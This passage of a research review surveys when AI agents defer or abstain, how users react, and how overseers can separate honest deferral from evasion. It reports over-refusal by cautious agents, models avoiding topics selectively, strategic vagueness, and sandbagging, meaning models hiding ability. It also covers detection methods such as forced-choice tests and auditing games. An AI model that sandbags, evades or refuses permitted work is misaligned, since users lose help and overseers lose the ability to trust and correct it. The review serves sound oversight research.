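| Received the revealing result and carried on | 27.6% |
| Never reached the revealing result | 8.6% |
| Acted before it could have known | 1.2% |

Agents that held back did so quickly, after an average of 0.5 to 2.7 further tool calls, depending on the model. In 74% of the failures, the agent had already received the revealing result. Liu and colleagues conclude that the failures stem mostly from poor compliance rather than lack of awareness.

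That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A tool result can contain a warning sign that the model doesn't recognize. In one task, location records put a user at two places about 7 kilometres apart within ten minutes, which is too fast for someone on foot. None of the models worked this out. Some relied on a checking tool that looked only at the times, and others assumed that the user was in transit.

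AgentAbstain also ends each test when the agent declines or asks a question, so it can't measure whether the agent would use the reply well. It gives equal credit for asking "Which patient?" and for refusing the task, although only the agent that asks is ready to finish the task.

Luo, Wen and Wang's *Agentic Abstention* (2026) looks more directly at timing. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the study adapts existing tests of online shopping, computer tasks and question answering so that some tasks become impossible. A task may be impossible because of the request, such as one with a false premise, or because of the environment, such as a shop that doesn't stock the product. The study measures whether an agent stops and how many steps it takes before stopping. AgentAbstain covers more kinds of problem, including conflicting evidence and emerging risks, and its pairs also penalize agents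 that hold back too often.

A step count doesn't show why an agent stopped. An agent that stops at step eight may have concluded that the task was impossible, or it may have run out of steps.

### Instructions to hold back

The easiest remedy is to describe in the prompt the situations in which a model should not answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found that this made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain correctly more often, without making them much more likely to abstain by mistake.

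Liu and colleagues tested two such prompts on agents. The mild prompt was a single sentence that allowed the agent to ask or decline if it lacked something it needed. The strong prompt required the agent to check that the request was clear, consistent and achievable, and to stop if any check failed. Each cell shows the results with no added prompt, with the mild prompt and with the strong prompt.

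| Model | Acted when it should | Held back when it should | Both tasks correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92% → 87% → 85% | 44% → 66% → 75% | 40% → 56% → 63% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87% → 81% → 88% | 43% → 58% → 67% | 37% → 48% → 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% → 66% → 56% | 79% → 88% → 93% | 59% → 56% → 51% |

With the strong prompt, Gemini 3 Flash went from well below average to a higher score than any model had without a prompt. For Claude, which was already cautious, both prompts did more harm than good. With the strong prompt, Claude held back on about 41% of the tasks it should have carried out.

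A prompt can make an agent more cautious about everything, or it can help the agent tell the two kinds of task apart. Liu and colleagues separated these effects using d′, a standard measure from signal detection theory that is zero when an agent can't tell the tasks apart at all. The strong prompt raised d′ from 1.49 to 1.90 for Gemini and from 1.32 to 1.80 for DeepSeek, but only from 1.73 to 1.77 for Claude, which became more cautious but not much better at telling the tasks apart. The test also favored the strong prompt because its writers knew which problems the benchmark contained, whereas a company writing instructions for its own agent would not know in advance what could go wrong.

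### Searching a source that has failed

Deferral also requires an agent to recognize when its search is not making progress. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* by deliberately breaking a search tool. Their agents answered questions that required two facts, such as who a person is and then something about that person. Each question came with ten paragraphs, two of which contained the facts. The agent had eight actions in total, and could use each to search the paragraphs, look up a keyword or give its answer.

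When the tool failed, it returned a paragraph from an unrelated question. In some runs it failed throughout, while in others it recovered after one, two or three failures, failed from the third result on, or worked normally. An agent that always gave up immediately or never gave up would therefore do badly.

After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy whether the result was useful or useless. The question appeared only in the copy, so it could not affect the search. The models called 97–100% of a failing tool's results useless. When they first found a relevant paragraph, all but one of the models checked recognized it 77–98% of the time, and the exception, Qwen2.5-7B, did so 57% of the time, so they were not simply calling every result useless.

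But most agents kept searching anyway. After five results in a row that they had judged useless, five of the seven agents answered on at most 7% of questions. Qwen3-8B answered on 1 of 292 such questions and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1 of 284, although Haiku was right on 114 of its 284 when made to answer at that point. In one case, Haiku had already recalled that a person named Barlow was in a band, but it kept searching until it ran out of actions.

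### Separating the evidence from the clock

Comparing how often an agent answers after four or five useless results with how often it answers after one or two can't reliably show whether those results make it stop. If the tool has been failing from the start, more failures also mean that more time has passed. A simulated agent that stopped at a fixed time scored as high as +0.5 on this measure, as though it were responding to the evidence.

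Zhang and colleagues therefore compare agents at the same step. Suppose an agent has seen four results. In one history it judged all four useless. In the other it judged the second one useful and the rest useless. Their "time-matched contrast", written Δ, is:

Δ = chance of answering after only useless results − chance of answering after a useless latest result but an earlier useful one

If the agent answers 40% of the time in the all-useless history and 10% of the time in the other, Δ is +0.30, so a long run of useless results makes it more likely to stop. If it decides based only on how many results it has seen, it answers equally often in both and Δ is zero. The calculation combines decisions made after three to six results and leaves out the last action because every agent has one final chance to answer there.

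A negative Δ means that the agent is more likely to answer when it has found something useful, which can be sensible. Zhang and colleagues therefore also estimated the effect of useless results separately from that of earlier useful ones. For the three smallest open models, each further useless result lowered the chance of answering by 1 to 2 percentage points. If an agent were learning from its failed searches, that chance should have clearly increased.

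### What prompts changed

One possible explanation is that the agents didn't know they could answer without evidence, or how many actions they had left. Zhang and colleagues added such information to the prompt and measured Δ each time.

| What the agent was told | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | −0.11 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| It may answer from memory | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.32 | +0.01 |
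| How many actions remain | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| To answer after five useless results in a row | −0.31 | +0.09 | −0.18 | +0.08 |
| The price of each search | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.19 | +0.09 |
| Its running count of useless results | −0.24 | −0.14 | −0.15 | Not tested |

These prompts often changed when the agents answered, but seldom made them respond to the evidence. Allowing Qwen3-8B to answer from memory made it stop too early. When the tool would have recovered after three failures, the model answered 55% of questions before seeing any real result.

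Telling the three smaller models how many actions remained mostly made them wait until the last one to answer. When Zhang and colleagues raised the limit from eight actions to sixteen, these agents moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth. They made about twice as many searches on a failing tool and got no more answers right. This is a problem for tests that give agents a fixed number of steps and measure when they give up, such as Luo, Wen and Wang's, because an agent that stops near the end may do so only because it knows the limit.

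Even an exact instruction to answer after five useless results worked only partly, and only for two of the four models. Keeping count for the agent didn't help. Turning on a reasoning mode raised the share of questions that Qwen3-32B answered from memory when the tool was failing from 11% to 97%. But with that mode on, the model also answered too early on 47% of questions where the tool would have recovered after two failures.

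When the main tool failed throughout and the agents had a working backup, the two Qwen3 models switched to it after the first useless result. Llama-3.1-8B had switched on only 17% of questions by its fourth action, and its success rate was 5%, compared with 50% when the main tool worked.

### Enforcing the stop

Finally, the researchers forced the agent to answer after five results in a row that it judged useless, by having the software running it remove every other option. Δ rose to between +0.33 and +0.37 for the four open models. Δ was bound to be positive because the software now enforced the behavior it measures, so the real test is whether the agents got more questions right. The table shows success rates averaged over all six patterns of failure and recovery.

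| Model | No help | Told how many actions remain | Enforced stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19% | 33% | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 31% | 33% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45% | 46% | 47% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51% | 58% | 57% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | Not tested | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63% | Not tested | 65% |
| Search-R1 | 40% | Not tested | 43% |

The enforced stop helped every model, although the gain for Claude Sonnet 5 could be chance. Telling the open models how many actions remained worked about as well overall, and much better for Qwen2.5-7B. But the enforced stop has the advantage of not depending on the deadline. When the agents had sixteen actions instead of eight, they still answered at the same point and didn't waste the extra searches. Combining the two methods worked at least as well as either one alone, within a margin of 5 percentage points.

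Some of the gain came from making the agent answer before it ran out of actions. When the software used random "useless" signals to decide when to stop the agents, given as often as the real ones but at the wrong times, success was only 1 to 3 percentage points lower than with the agents' own judgments. A simple program that called a result useless if it shared few words with the question did about as well as the agents' judgments. Asking for those judgments takes three to five extra model calls per question. For three of the open models, software could avoid these calls by extracting the judgments from the reasoning the agent had already written, with almost no loss of accuracy.

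The results held up on 300 new questions and on a different task, deciding whether a factual claim was true. On that task, the enforced stop raised success by 13 to 20 percentage points. Guesses there are right half the time, so there is more to gain by answering. When the broken tool returned paragraphs on the right topic but without the answer, the models called 76–97% of them useless. The models were somewhat more willing to stop, but even after five such results, they answered at most 21% of questions.

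The limit of five suited this experiment, in which the tool either recovered within three failures or never did. Zhang and colleagues chose five because it worked best on a separate set of practice questions, and an agent couldn't have known that a sixth search would fail. In a further test in which the tool recovered later, the enforced stop sometimes ended the search just before the tool started working again. With a real search engine, the designer would have to measure how often searches succeed after a run of failures.

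More capable models may need less help. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that partly responded to the evidence without prompting, although it still used all its actions on 45% of the questions where the enforced stop would have ended the search. Four of the other six agents had only about 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the experiments did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

### Whether agents act on their own confidence

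An agent might keep searching because it expects the next search to work. To test this, Zhang and colleagues asked the three smaller models to estimate their chance of success if they continued and if they answered at once. Qwen3-8B did overestimate the value of continuing. But when their own estimates favored answering, Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of 595 points and Qwen2.5-7B at 267 of 2,443.

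This shows that the agents' stated estimates didn't control what they did. The agents may still have acted on their internal confidence, because a model's stated confidence can be a poor guide to how likely it is to be right. To test whether they did, researchers would have to read a confidence signal from the model's activations, change it, and see whether the model became more or less likely to stop.

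An agent should sometimes stop searching without giving an answer. In these experiments, a wrong answer scored the same as no answer, so guessing could not lower an agent's score. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 40% of the time when the software made it answer after five useless results. If a correct answer earned 1 point and a mistake lost 3, those answers would average 0.4 − 3 × 0.6 = −1.4 points. The software should then still end the search, but let the agent report that the tool has failed and return to the question when the tool works again.

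## How users respond when an AI system defers

A deferral is useful only if it leads the user to a better decision than the system's guess would have. Researchers have mostly studied systems that abstain, hedge, ask a question first or always answer. They know much less about what people do when a system promises an answer and delivers it later.

### When an answer is always available

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person was asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could also consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, which nearly always got these questions wrong. The researchers chose such questions because following the model would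 have been sensible if it were usually right.

In the first experiment, people without the model answered "I don't know" to 36% of the questions, and people with it did so for 6%. In a repeat that used prerecorded answers from the model, the shares were 44% and 3%. In the other three experiments, some participants also earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. The first figure in each cell is for people without the model, and the second is for people with it.

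| Experiment | "I don't know", no money at stake | Right answers, no money at stake | "I don't know", money at stake | Right answers, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second: participants also rated their confidence | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| Third: a reminder of the payment with every question | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| Fourth: the model's answer appeared automatically | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

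People with the model answered more questions but got fewer right, so its advice must have replaced some right answers they would otherwise have given. With no money at stake, their average confidence was 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for people without the model.

The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports three changes together, though they come from different comparisons. The fall from 44% to 3% is from the repeat. The fall in accuracy from 27% to 9% comes from pooling participants with no money at stake. The rise in confidence from 30% to 76% is from the second experiment, where "I don't know" fell from 17% to 1%.

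Having money at stake made people consult the model a little less and get more answers right, but they still answered far too often. In the second experiment, people with the model lost an average of about 6 cents a question and those without it lost about 1 cent, so both groups would have done better to decline every question.

The rise in confidence may depend on the task. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people also accepted an AI system's wrong answers about videos. Accuracy fell to around 20% among those who had not watched the relevant part, but people were about equally confident with and without the system.

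Marcoccia and colleagues found that people did much better with no model than with a wrong one, which suggests that withholding wrong answers would help. But they did not test a model that abstained, hedged or deferred, or one that was usually right. Someone who has just read that a model is withholding its answer may not behave like someone who never had a model.

### Decisions after an abstention

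In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) studied how 259 clinicians responded when an AI model deferred. The clinicians read about hospital patients who were short of breath because of pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or some combination of these, and chose treatments. They handled three cases alone and then six with a model that rated the likelihood of each condition. For half of the clinicians, the software replaced the ratings most likely to mislead them with the message "the model defers to you". The model gave no later rating in those cases, so this was a handover.

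The table covers only the decisions for which the model's rating was wrong or the software would have withheld it.

| | Right decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Misleading rating shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Rating withheld, with the message | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the bad ratings prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. The difference between 55% and 62% could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was statistically significant. Every clinician who received the message had first confirmed that it contained no opinion about the patient. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some still took it to mean that the condition was absent. Alternatively, the ratings still on the screen may have drawn attention to the other conditions.

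Experience with decision-support tools may help. Clinicians who had never used one missed a share of needed treatments that was 13 percentage points higher than when they worked alone, compared with 2 points higher for those who had. But the experienced group also included more doctors and older people, and the study was too small to separate the effect of experience from those of profession and age.

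In an earlier experiment, a similar message improved accuracy. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people whether photos from wildlife cameras contained an animal. A model was unsure about every photo, and the researchers chose the photos so that its guesses were right exactly half the time. People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% of the time when they read that the model had deferred. They may have improved because they expected a hard photo and looked more carefully.

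Showing people the model's guess made them less accurate. They were right about 59% of the time when they saw both the message and the guess, and about 56% when they saw the guess alone. On photos the model got wrong, people who saw only its guess were right 42% of the time, compared with 51% under the other conditions.

A difference between the two experiments could explain their conflicting results. Each photo raised a single question, so participants had no other answers to look at when the system deferred, whereas the clinicians saw a gap beside other ratings for the same patient. A system that answers some parts of a question and defers on others should therefore state that it has not ruled anything out on the deferred parts, although nobody has tested whether this wording would work.

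### How abstaining affects later advice

An abstention can also change how people treat the system's next answer. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied this in an experiment with preregistered hypotheses. They recruited 600 people and analysed the results of the 455 who passed checks, such as one on whether they understood the instructions.

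Each participant made eight personal finance decisions, such as how to invest $5,000 for three to five years. Each decision had two good options and two or three poor ones. Participants chose an option, read the AI advisor's message, and then kept or changed their choice. They never learned whether they or the advisor had been right.

For one group, the advisor gave a recommendation on every question. For the other, it displayed "No advice available" on two questions picked at random from the third to the sixth. Because the withholding was random and all the advice in both groups was correct, a more accurate advisor could not explain any later difference between the groups. On the last two questions, the advisor always recommended a good option that the participant had not chosen, and the researchers recorded how often people switched to it.

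They divided participants by how expert people thought they were. The 115 with the highest self-ratings were the "experts".

| Last two questions | Advice every time | Advice withheld twice earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts who accepted the advice | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Others who accepted it | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Good final choices, self-rated experts | 78% | 87% |
| Good final choices, others | 90% | 85% |

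The fall in acceptance among the others could be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups' responses was statistically significant (p = 0.016). How people responded to the withholding depended on whether they believed they were experts, and their initial accuracy did not predict it. On the first two questions, the self-rated experts initially chose a good option 79% of the time and the others 74%.

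Wolczynski and colleagues explain the result by mental effort. People who trust their own judgment have to weigh each recommendation against it, so an occasional abstention spares them some of that effort. People who find the questions hard rely on the advice, and an abstention leaves them to work out the answer alone. After the tasks, experts whose advisor had sometimes abstained rated the burden of dealing with it at 2.14 out of 5, compared with 2.64 for experts who had always received advice. Non-experts rated it 2.81 in both groups.

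Before the first abstention, experts who had made a poor choice accepted advice about equally often in the two groups (61% and 57%). Afterwards, they accepted it 67% of the time in the group with abstentions and 41% of the time in the group without. Constant advice seems to have made the experts less willing to listen, and abstaining prevented most of that decline.

But the evidence that mental effort is the cause is weak. In the statistical model, lower burden accounted for only 2.3 of the roughly 15 percentage points by which acceptance rose. People also rated their burden after deciding, so their decisions could have influenced the ratings. The group that always received advice also encountered disagreement more often, about three times per person compared with once. Experts who encountered more disagreement did not accept less advice later, but that comparison included only 55 people.

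Abstaining also led to fewer good final choices. On the four questions where the advisor could withhold its advice, people chose well 83% of the time, compared with 91% for those who always received advice. On the last two questions, the groups were almost equal overall, at 86% and 87%. A real system would do better than this if it withheld mainly bad advice.

Participants had read that the advisor spoke only when its input would be highly valuable, so an abstention without that explanation might have a worse effect. The message also gave no reason for abstaining and did not promise a later recommendation. A system that defers gives its recommendation later, so deferring may only postpone the user's effort of weighing it.

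### People prefer a wrong answer to none

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 599 people to rate 18 responses to questions on subjects such as health and law. Some responses were true, some were false, and for most participants two or four were abstentions, which the researchers call refusals. People recognized that the false answers were less accurate than the true ones, but were still more satisfied with the false answers than with "I am unable to answer that question".

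On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated their satisfaction with answers, true or false, about 1.9 points higher than with abstentions, but they rated true answers only 0.75 points higher than false ones. A developer who trains a model on such ratings will reward guessing. However, these participants did not need the answers for anything and lost nothing by receiving a false one.

Giving a reason for abstaining helped when abstentions were rare. When the system abstained two times in 18, adding a clause such as "as I found conflicting information" raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91. When it abstained four times in 18, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance. People rated the abstaining system's other answers as no more accurate than those of a system that always answered.

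### Hedged answers and clarifying questions

Nahar and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's confidence in a language model and their reliance on it.

The effect of such a warning depends on which part of the answer it covers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared warnings attached to individual tokens, to relations within an answer, and to the answer as a whole. Token-level warnings made people agree with the AI more often. Warnings about the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers. Warnings about relations also lowered people's confidence, but they led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches as well, perhaps because people treated the warnings as a substitute for checking.

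A clarifying question is the closest tested case to a full deferral, because the system waits for evidence before it answers. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before it answered. Two of the three answers each person received broke a stated requirement. For example, the assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install the lock themselves, then recommend one that would take two weeks to arrive when the user needed it within a week.

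People who had answered the assistant's questions spent 55 seconds reading each response, compared with 81 for the others, and were more satisfied. They accepted 52% of the faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39% for the others. They accepted 60% when the mistake concerned something the assistant had asked about and 43% when it concerned something else. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the exchange makes people feel understood, so they see less need to check. A system that returns the next day with evidence might have the same effect, but the researchers did not test a delay.

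### What to do with a deferral

These experiments suggest some advice for users, although none tested it. Suppose a traveler asks whether she needs a visa for a stopover. The system replies that it found conflicting rules, that the consulate should confirm by noon tomorrow, and that it will answer by one o'clock.

When an AI system defers because visa rules conflict, a traveler should first consider why it deferred. The conflict means that she may need a visa, just as a withheld rating meant that the patient might have pneumonia. She should then check whether she can get confirmation in time. The consulate may be closed tomorrow, or she may be able to phone it today. If she can't get confirmation, she should decide with the evidence she has.

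If the system has not given its current best estimate, the user should ask for one, with a probability. In the wildlife experiment, a bare guess misled people even though it was no better than a coin toss. Writing down her own view before asking would probably help.

Suppose the estimate is an 80% chance that she needs no visa, and she will cancel the trip if she needs one. The fare goes up by $90 tonight. If she waits, she has an 80% chance of paying the extra $90, an average loss of $72. If she buys now and can cancel for $50, she has a 20% chance of losing the $50, an average loss of $10, so she should buy. If the ticket costs $600 and is nonrefundable, buying now loses an average of $120, so she should wait.

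When the system does answer, she should check its answer as carefully as she would an immediate one. She can ask to see what the consulate wrote and make sure it covers her passport and the length of her stopover.

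## How an overseer can tell honest deferral from evasion

Suppose the harbour system replies at noon that it needs more evidence about the valve. The overseer (whoever sets, checks and corrects the system's behavior) can't tell from this reply alone which of three reasons explains it. The system may lack evidence. It may have an inspection record that settles the question but be unable to interpret it. Or it may be avoiding the question, perhaps because the terminal's owner supplied the system and trained it to say little about the company's accidents. This last case is evasion, which means deferring or abstaining for a reason other than lack of evidence, such as to avoid effort, blame or controversy.

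Reading the reply more closely doesn't help an overseer much. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) examined 44 responses that ended with "I don't know", all from models trained with penalties for mistakes. Some of these abstentions prevented an error, while others were on questions that models with lower penalties often got right. The two groups had similar wording, because a model can only go by how hard a question seems to it. The overseer therefore needs other evidence, and an economic theory of expert advice helps identify what kind.

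### Experts who protect their reputations

Backus and Little's *I Don't Know* (2020) analyses a game between a decision-maker and an expert. In its example, the head of an environmental agency asks a scientist whether a chemical is harmful. A good expert learns the truth if the research literature contains it, and otherwise learns that the question is unanswerable. A bad expert learns neither the answer nor whether there is one. The expert then reports "harmful", "harmless" or "I don't know". He cares mainly about his reputation, which is how likely the decision-maker thinks it is that he is good.

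Suppose half of all experts are good, half of all questions are answerable and half of all chemicals are harmful. Out of 100 experts, 25 are good and have an answerable question, 25 are good and have an unanswerable one, and 50 are bad. If everyone is honest, the last two groups admit that they don't know. That makes 75 experts, and 25 of them are good. An expert who admits ignorance therefore has a reputation of 1/3, meaning a one in three chance of being good.

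Now suppose one of the 75 guesses, and the decision-maker later finds out whether the chemical is harmful. Half the time the guess is right, and he looks exactly like an expert who knew, with a reputation of 1. Half the time it is wrong, which reveals only that he didn't know. Good experts with unanswerable questions didn't know either, so his reputation is 1/3, the same as if he had admitted it. On average, guessing gives him:

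1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3

Every expert who doesn't know the answer guesses, because a guess can't make him look worse than admitting ignorance and may make him look better. This advantage shrinks but doesn't disappear once the decision-maker expects guessing. A right answer then gives the expert a reputation of only 3/5, because some right answers are lucky, and a guess gives him about 0.47 on average.

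This argument assumes that experts with the same incentives behave the same way, so the decision-maker can't conclude that only bad experts guess. Backus and Little acknowledge that without this assumption, she could treat every wrong guess as proof of incompetence, and checking answers would sometimes be enough to make experts honest. Checking still wouldn't be enough in this example, where a guess would be worth 1/2 and an admission 1/3.

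### Checking whether the question had an answer

If the decision-maker instead finds out later whether the question was answerable, perhaps by asking other scientists how good the evidence was, a good expert faced with an unanswerable question can now admit ignorance safely. He knows that the check will confirm the question was unanswerable, and that it would expose him if he claimed to know.

A bad expert can't tell whether a question is answerable. If everyone else is honest, admitting ignorance gives him a reputation of 1/2 on an unanswerable question, where all experts give the same reply, and 0 on an answerable one, where a good expert would have known. That averages 1/4. Guessing gives him 1 on an answerable question and 0 on an unanswerable one, which averages 1/2, so he is tempted to guess. But as more bad experts guess, the reputation from claiming to know falls and the reputation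 from admitting ignorance rises. In this example, the two options are equally good for him when bad experts guess half the time.

For everyone to be honest, a bad expert must gain at least as much from admitting ignorance as from guessing. If p_g is the share of experts who are good and p_e the share of questions that are answerable, this requires (1 − p_e) × p_g ≥ p_e, or:

p_e ≤ p_g / (1 + p_g)

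If half of the experts are good, full honesty is possible only when at most a third of the questions are answerable. In a supplement to the article, Backus and Little show that also checking the answer makes honesty easier, because a guess then succeeds only if the question is answerable and the answer is correct. In the example, this lowers the value of a guess to 1/4, which makes full honesty just possible.

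An expert may also admit ignorance because he wants the agency to make a good decision. Backus and Little add the quality of the decision to his reputation, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculate how heavily he has to weigh the decision before he is always honest. Their formulas give these results when all three probabilities are one half:

| What the decision-maker later learns | What experts who don't know do if they care only slightly about the decision | Weight on the decision needed for full honesty |
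|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All guess | 2.67 |
| Whether the answer was right | All guess | 1.33 |
| Whether the question was answerable | Good experts admit it, bad experts guess half the time | 1 |
| Both | All admit it | 0 |

Checking only whether a question was answerable works under two further conditions. First, the expert has to care at least slightly about the decision. Otherwise, a good expert who knows that a chemical is harmful gains nothing by reporting that it is harmful rather than safe. Second, some questions have to be impossible for even a good expert to answer. If good experts can sometimes answer the hard questions, claiming to know the answer to one doesn't show that an expert is guessing.

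In the theory, if half of the experts are good and at least two thirds of the questions are answerable, bad experts always guess. An expert who admits ignorance must therefore be good.

### How far an AI system resembles the expert

The comparison works best for tests that count only right answers, because they too treat a wrong answer and "I don't know" alike. But the decision-maker can punish a wrong guess only by thinking less of the expert, whereas a trainer can deduct points for it. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and abstaining scores 0, then abstaining is the better choice below 75% confidence, even if the trainer never checks whether the question was answerable. Backus and Little's pessimism about checking answers therefore doesn't apply to tests that penalize mistakes.

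Good experts in the game always recognize an unanswerable question, but current AI systems often don't. The game's experts also never hide an answer they know. They all want to look competent, so they claim too much. An AI system may instead claim too little, because its training punished mistakes heavily or because its developer wanted it to avoid a subject. Checking answerability still helps, because it can show that a system asking for more evidence already has enough. However, it doesn't show whether the system can't answer or is avoiding the question.

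To find out whether a system is deferring honestly or evading, an overseer can put thousands of questions to identical copies of it, changing one detail at a time, which no agency head can do with a scientist.

### Planting questions

The most direct check is to mix in questions that the overseer knows to be answerable or unanswerable. For the harbour system, the overseer could supply the full report on an old accident at the terminal and ask for the cause, then repeat the question with the relevant pages removed. A third question could use a full report of equal difficulty about another company. The three explanations predict different results:

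| Why the system defers | Full report on the owner's accident | Relevant pages removed | Full report on another company |
|---|---|---|---|
| It lacks evidence | Rarely defers | Usually defers | Rarely defers |
| It lacks ability | Often defers | Usually defers | Often defers |
| It avoids the owner's accidents | Often defers | Usually defers | Rarely defers |

The planted questions need to resemble ordinary ones, or the system may treat them differently.

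For questions without a known status, Backus and Little suggest asking some experts only whether the evidence is solid. They also suggest paying a flat fee to an expert the decision-maker is unlikely to consult again, because that expert has less reason to protect his reputation. An overseer could similarly ask a second model only whether the documents settle the question. But a model from the same family may miss the same things as the first.

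An overseer can also test ability by making the system choose an answer. If it does well, it had the ability all along, but if it does badly, it may still be hiding what it knows. Neuropsychologists use forced-choice tests to detect people who exaggerate an impairment, and *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applies the idea to language models. Someone who knows nothing about 100 four-option questions will get about 25 right. A score of 10 would occur by luck less than once in a thousand tests, so it suggests the person recognizes the right answers and avoids them.

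A normal score doesn't rule out hidden ability. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) describes a pilot study in which small models were told to underperform. None of the 12 conditions produced a score significantly below chance. Llama-3-8B followed its instructions mostly by choosing options according to their position in the list, which gives a score close to chance if the right answers are evenly spread across positions. In a harder test, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors could not reliably tell models that were hiding an ability from models that weren't, and wrongly accused some of the honest ones.

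### Comparing topics

An overseer can also compare how often a system defers on different topics. Suppose it answers questions about the terminal's owner and about other companies, and some questions on each topic are harder than others. In this invented example, one system is honest and the other avoids questions about the owner:

| Questions | Easy ones deferred | Hard ones deferred | Share that are hard | All questions deferred |
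|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other companies, either system | 10% | 60% | 40% | 30% |
| The owner, honest system | 10% | 60% | 80% | 50% |
| The owner, evasive system | 25% | 75% | 10% | 30% |

The overall rates are misleading for both systems. The honest system defers more often on questions about the owner only because those questions were harder. The evasive system defers equally often on both topics overall because its questions about the owner were mostly easy. Among questions of the same difficulty, the evasive system defers 15 percentage points more often when the question is about the owner, while the honest system shows no difference.

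The overseer should measure a topic's difficulty by the accuracy of other systems or people, not by the system's own accuracy. If the system deliberately does badly on a topic, its own accuracy will make the topic look hard and its deferrals look reasonable. Gaps between topics can also arise by chance. With 100 easy questions on each topic, the 15-point gap has a margin of error of about 10 points. An overseer who compares 40 topics using the usual 5% significance level should expect about two false alarms.

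The same kind of comparison can reveal whether a system treats some groups of people unfairly. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) show in *Confidential Guardian* that a dishonest lender could make a model artificially unsure about applicants the lender doesn't want, then send them through a slow review instead of openly rejecting them. An accuracy audit would miss this because the model's predictions would still be right. Their check compares the model's confidence with its accuracy on cases whose outcomes are known. If the model is 60% confident about a group of applicants but right about 95% of them, its doubt is unjustified. The method also includes a cryptographic proof that the confidence figures come from the model the lender actually uses. The check needs enough known cases from the affected group, and a gap between confidence and accuracy may come from poor calibration rather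 than dishonesty.

### Evidence of selective avoidance

The clearest evidence that models treat matched requests differently concerns refusals. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked models for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, such as organizing a petition, and changed only the names of the cities and the government. In English, four models developed in China refused 86.1% of requests about China, 24.0% of those about a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those about a fictional place. American models refused 22.9% of requests about China and almost none about the other places.

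A broader comparison in the same study was much less informative. Chinese models refused more than American ones, and this gap was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests than for non-political requests of similar severity. But that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.243), and it disappeared when Liu and colleagues left out two of the American models. Changing only the place names gave a clear result because it held the rest of the request constant.

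The study also tested whether the models could tell the requests apart. The Chinese models refused 42% of requests that criticized a government without organizing anyone. When asked only to classify such requests, the three models that never refused to do so correctly identified 95.2% of them as not organizing anyone. Lack of ability therefore doesn't explain the refusals, but the study can't determine whether regulation, training data or something else does.

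Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, used a different control. They asked nine models, most of them from 2023, 145 questions about Chinese politics. When asked in Chinese, models from China refused 10–60% of the time, and the others refused less than 3% of the time. On the 30 less sensitive topics, the two groups' refusal rates were much closer, so general caution or weakness can't fully account for the gap. The study is observational, and Pan and Xu caution that it doesn't prove regulation caused the refusals.

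An overseer who counts only refusals will miss other ways of avoiding a question. In the study by Liu and colleagues, deflections, such as directing the user to official channels, made up 2% of the Chinese models' answers to political requests in English and 23% in Chinese. When asked about internet censorship in China, one model in Pan and Xu's study left out how the censorship works and described the government as managing the internet lawfully.

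*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found a similar pattern in replies to people's unpopular opinions. When a user accused political groups of hypocrisy and cited hostile online comments, models replied that online discussions can become heated, responding to the least contested part of the post and ignoring the accusation. A search for phrases like "I don't know" would miss these replies. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) uses another model to look for "strategic vagueness", including phrases such as "experts say". That can detect vague wording, but the overseer still has to check whether the evidence supported a firmer answer.

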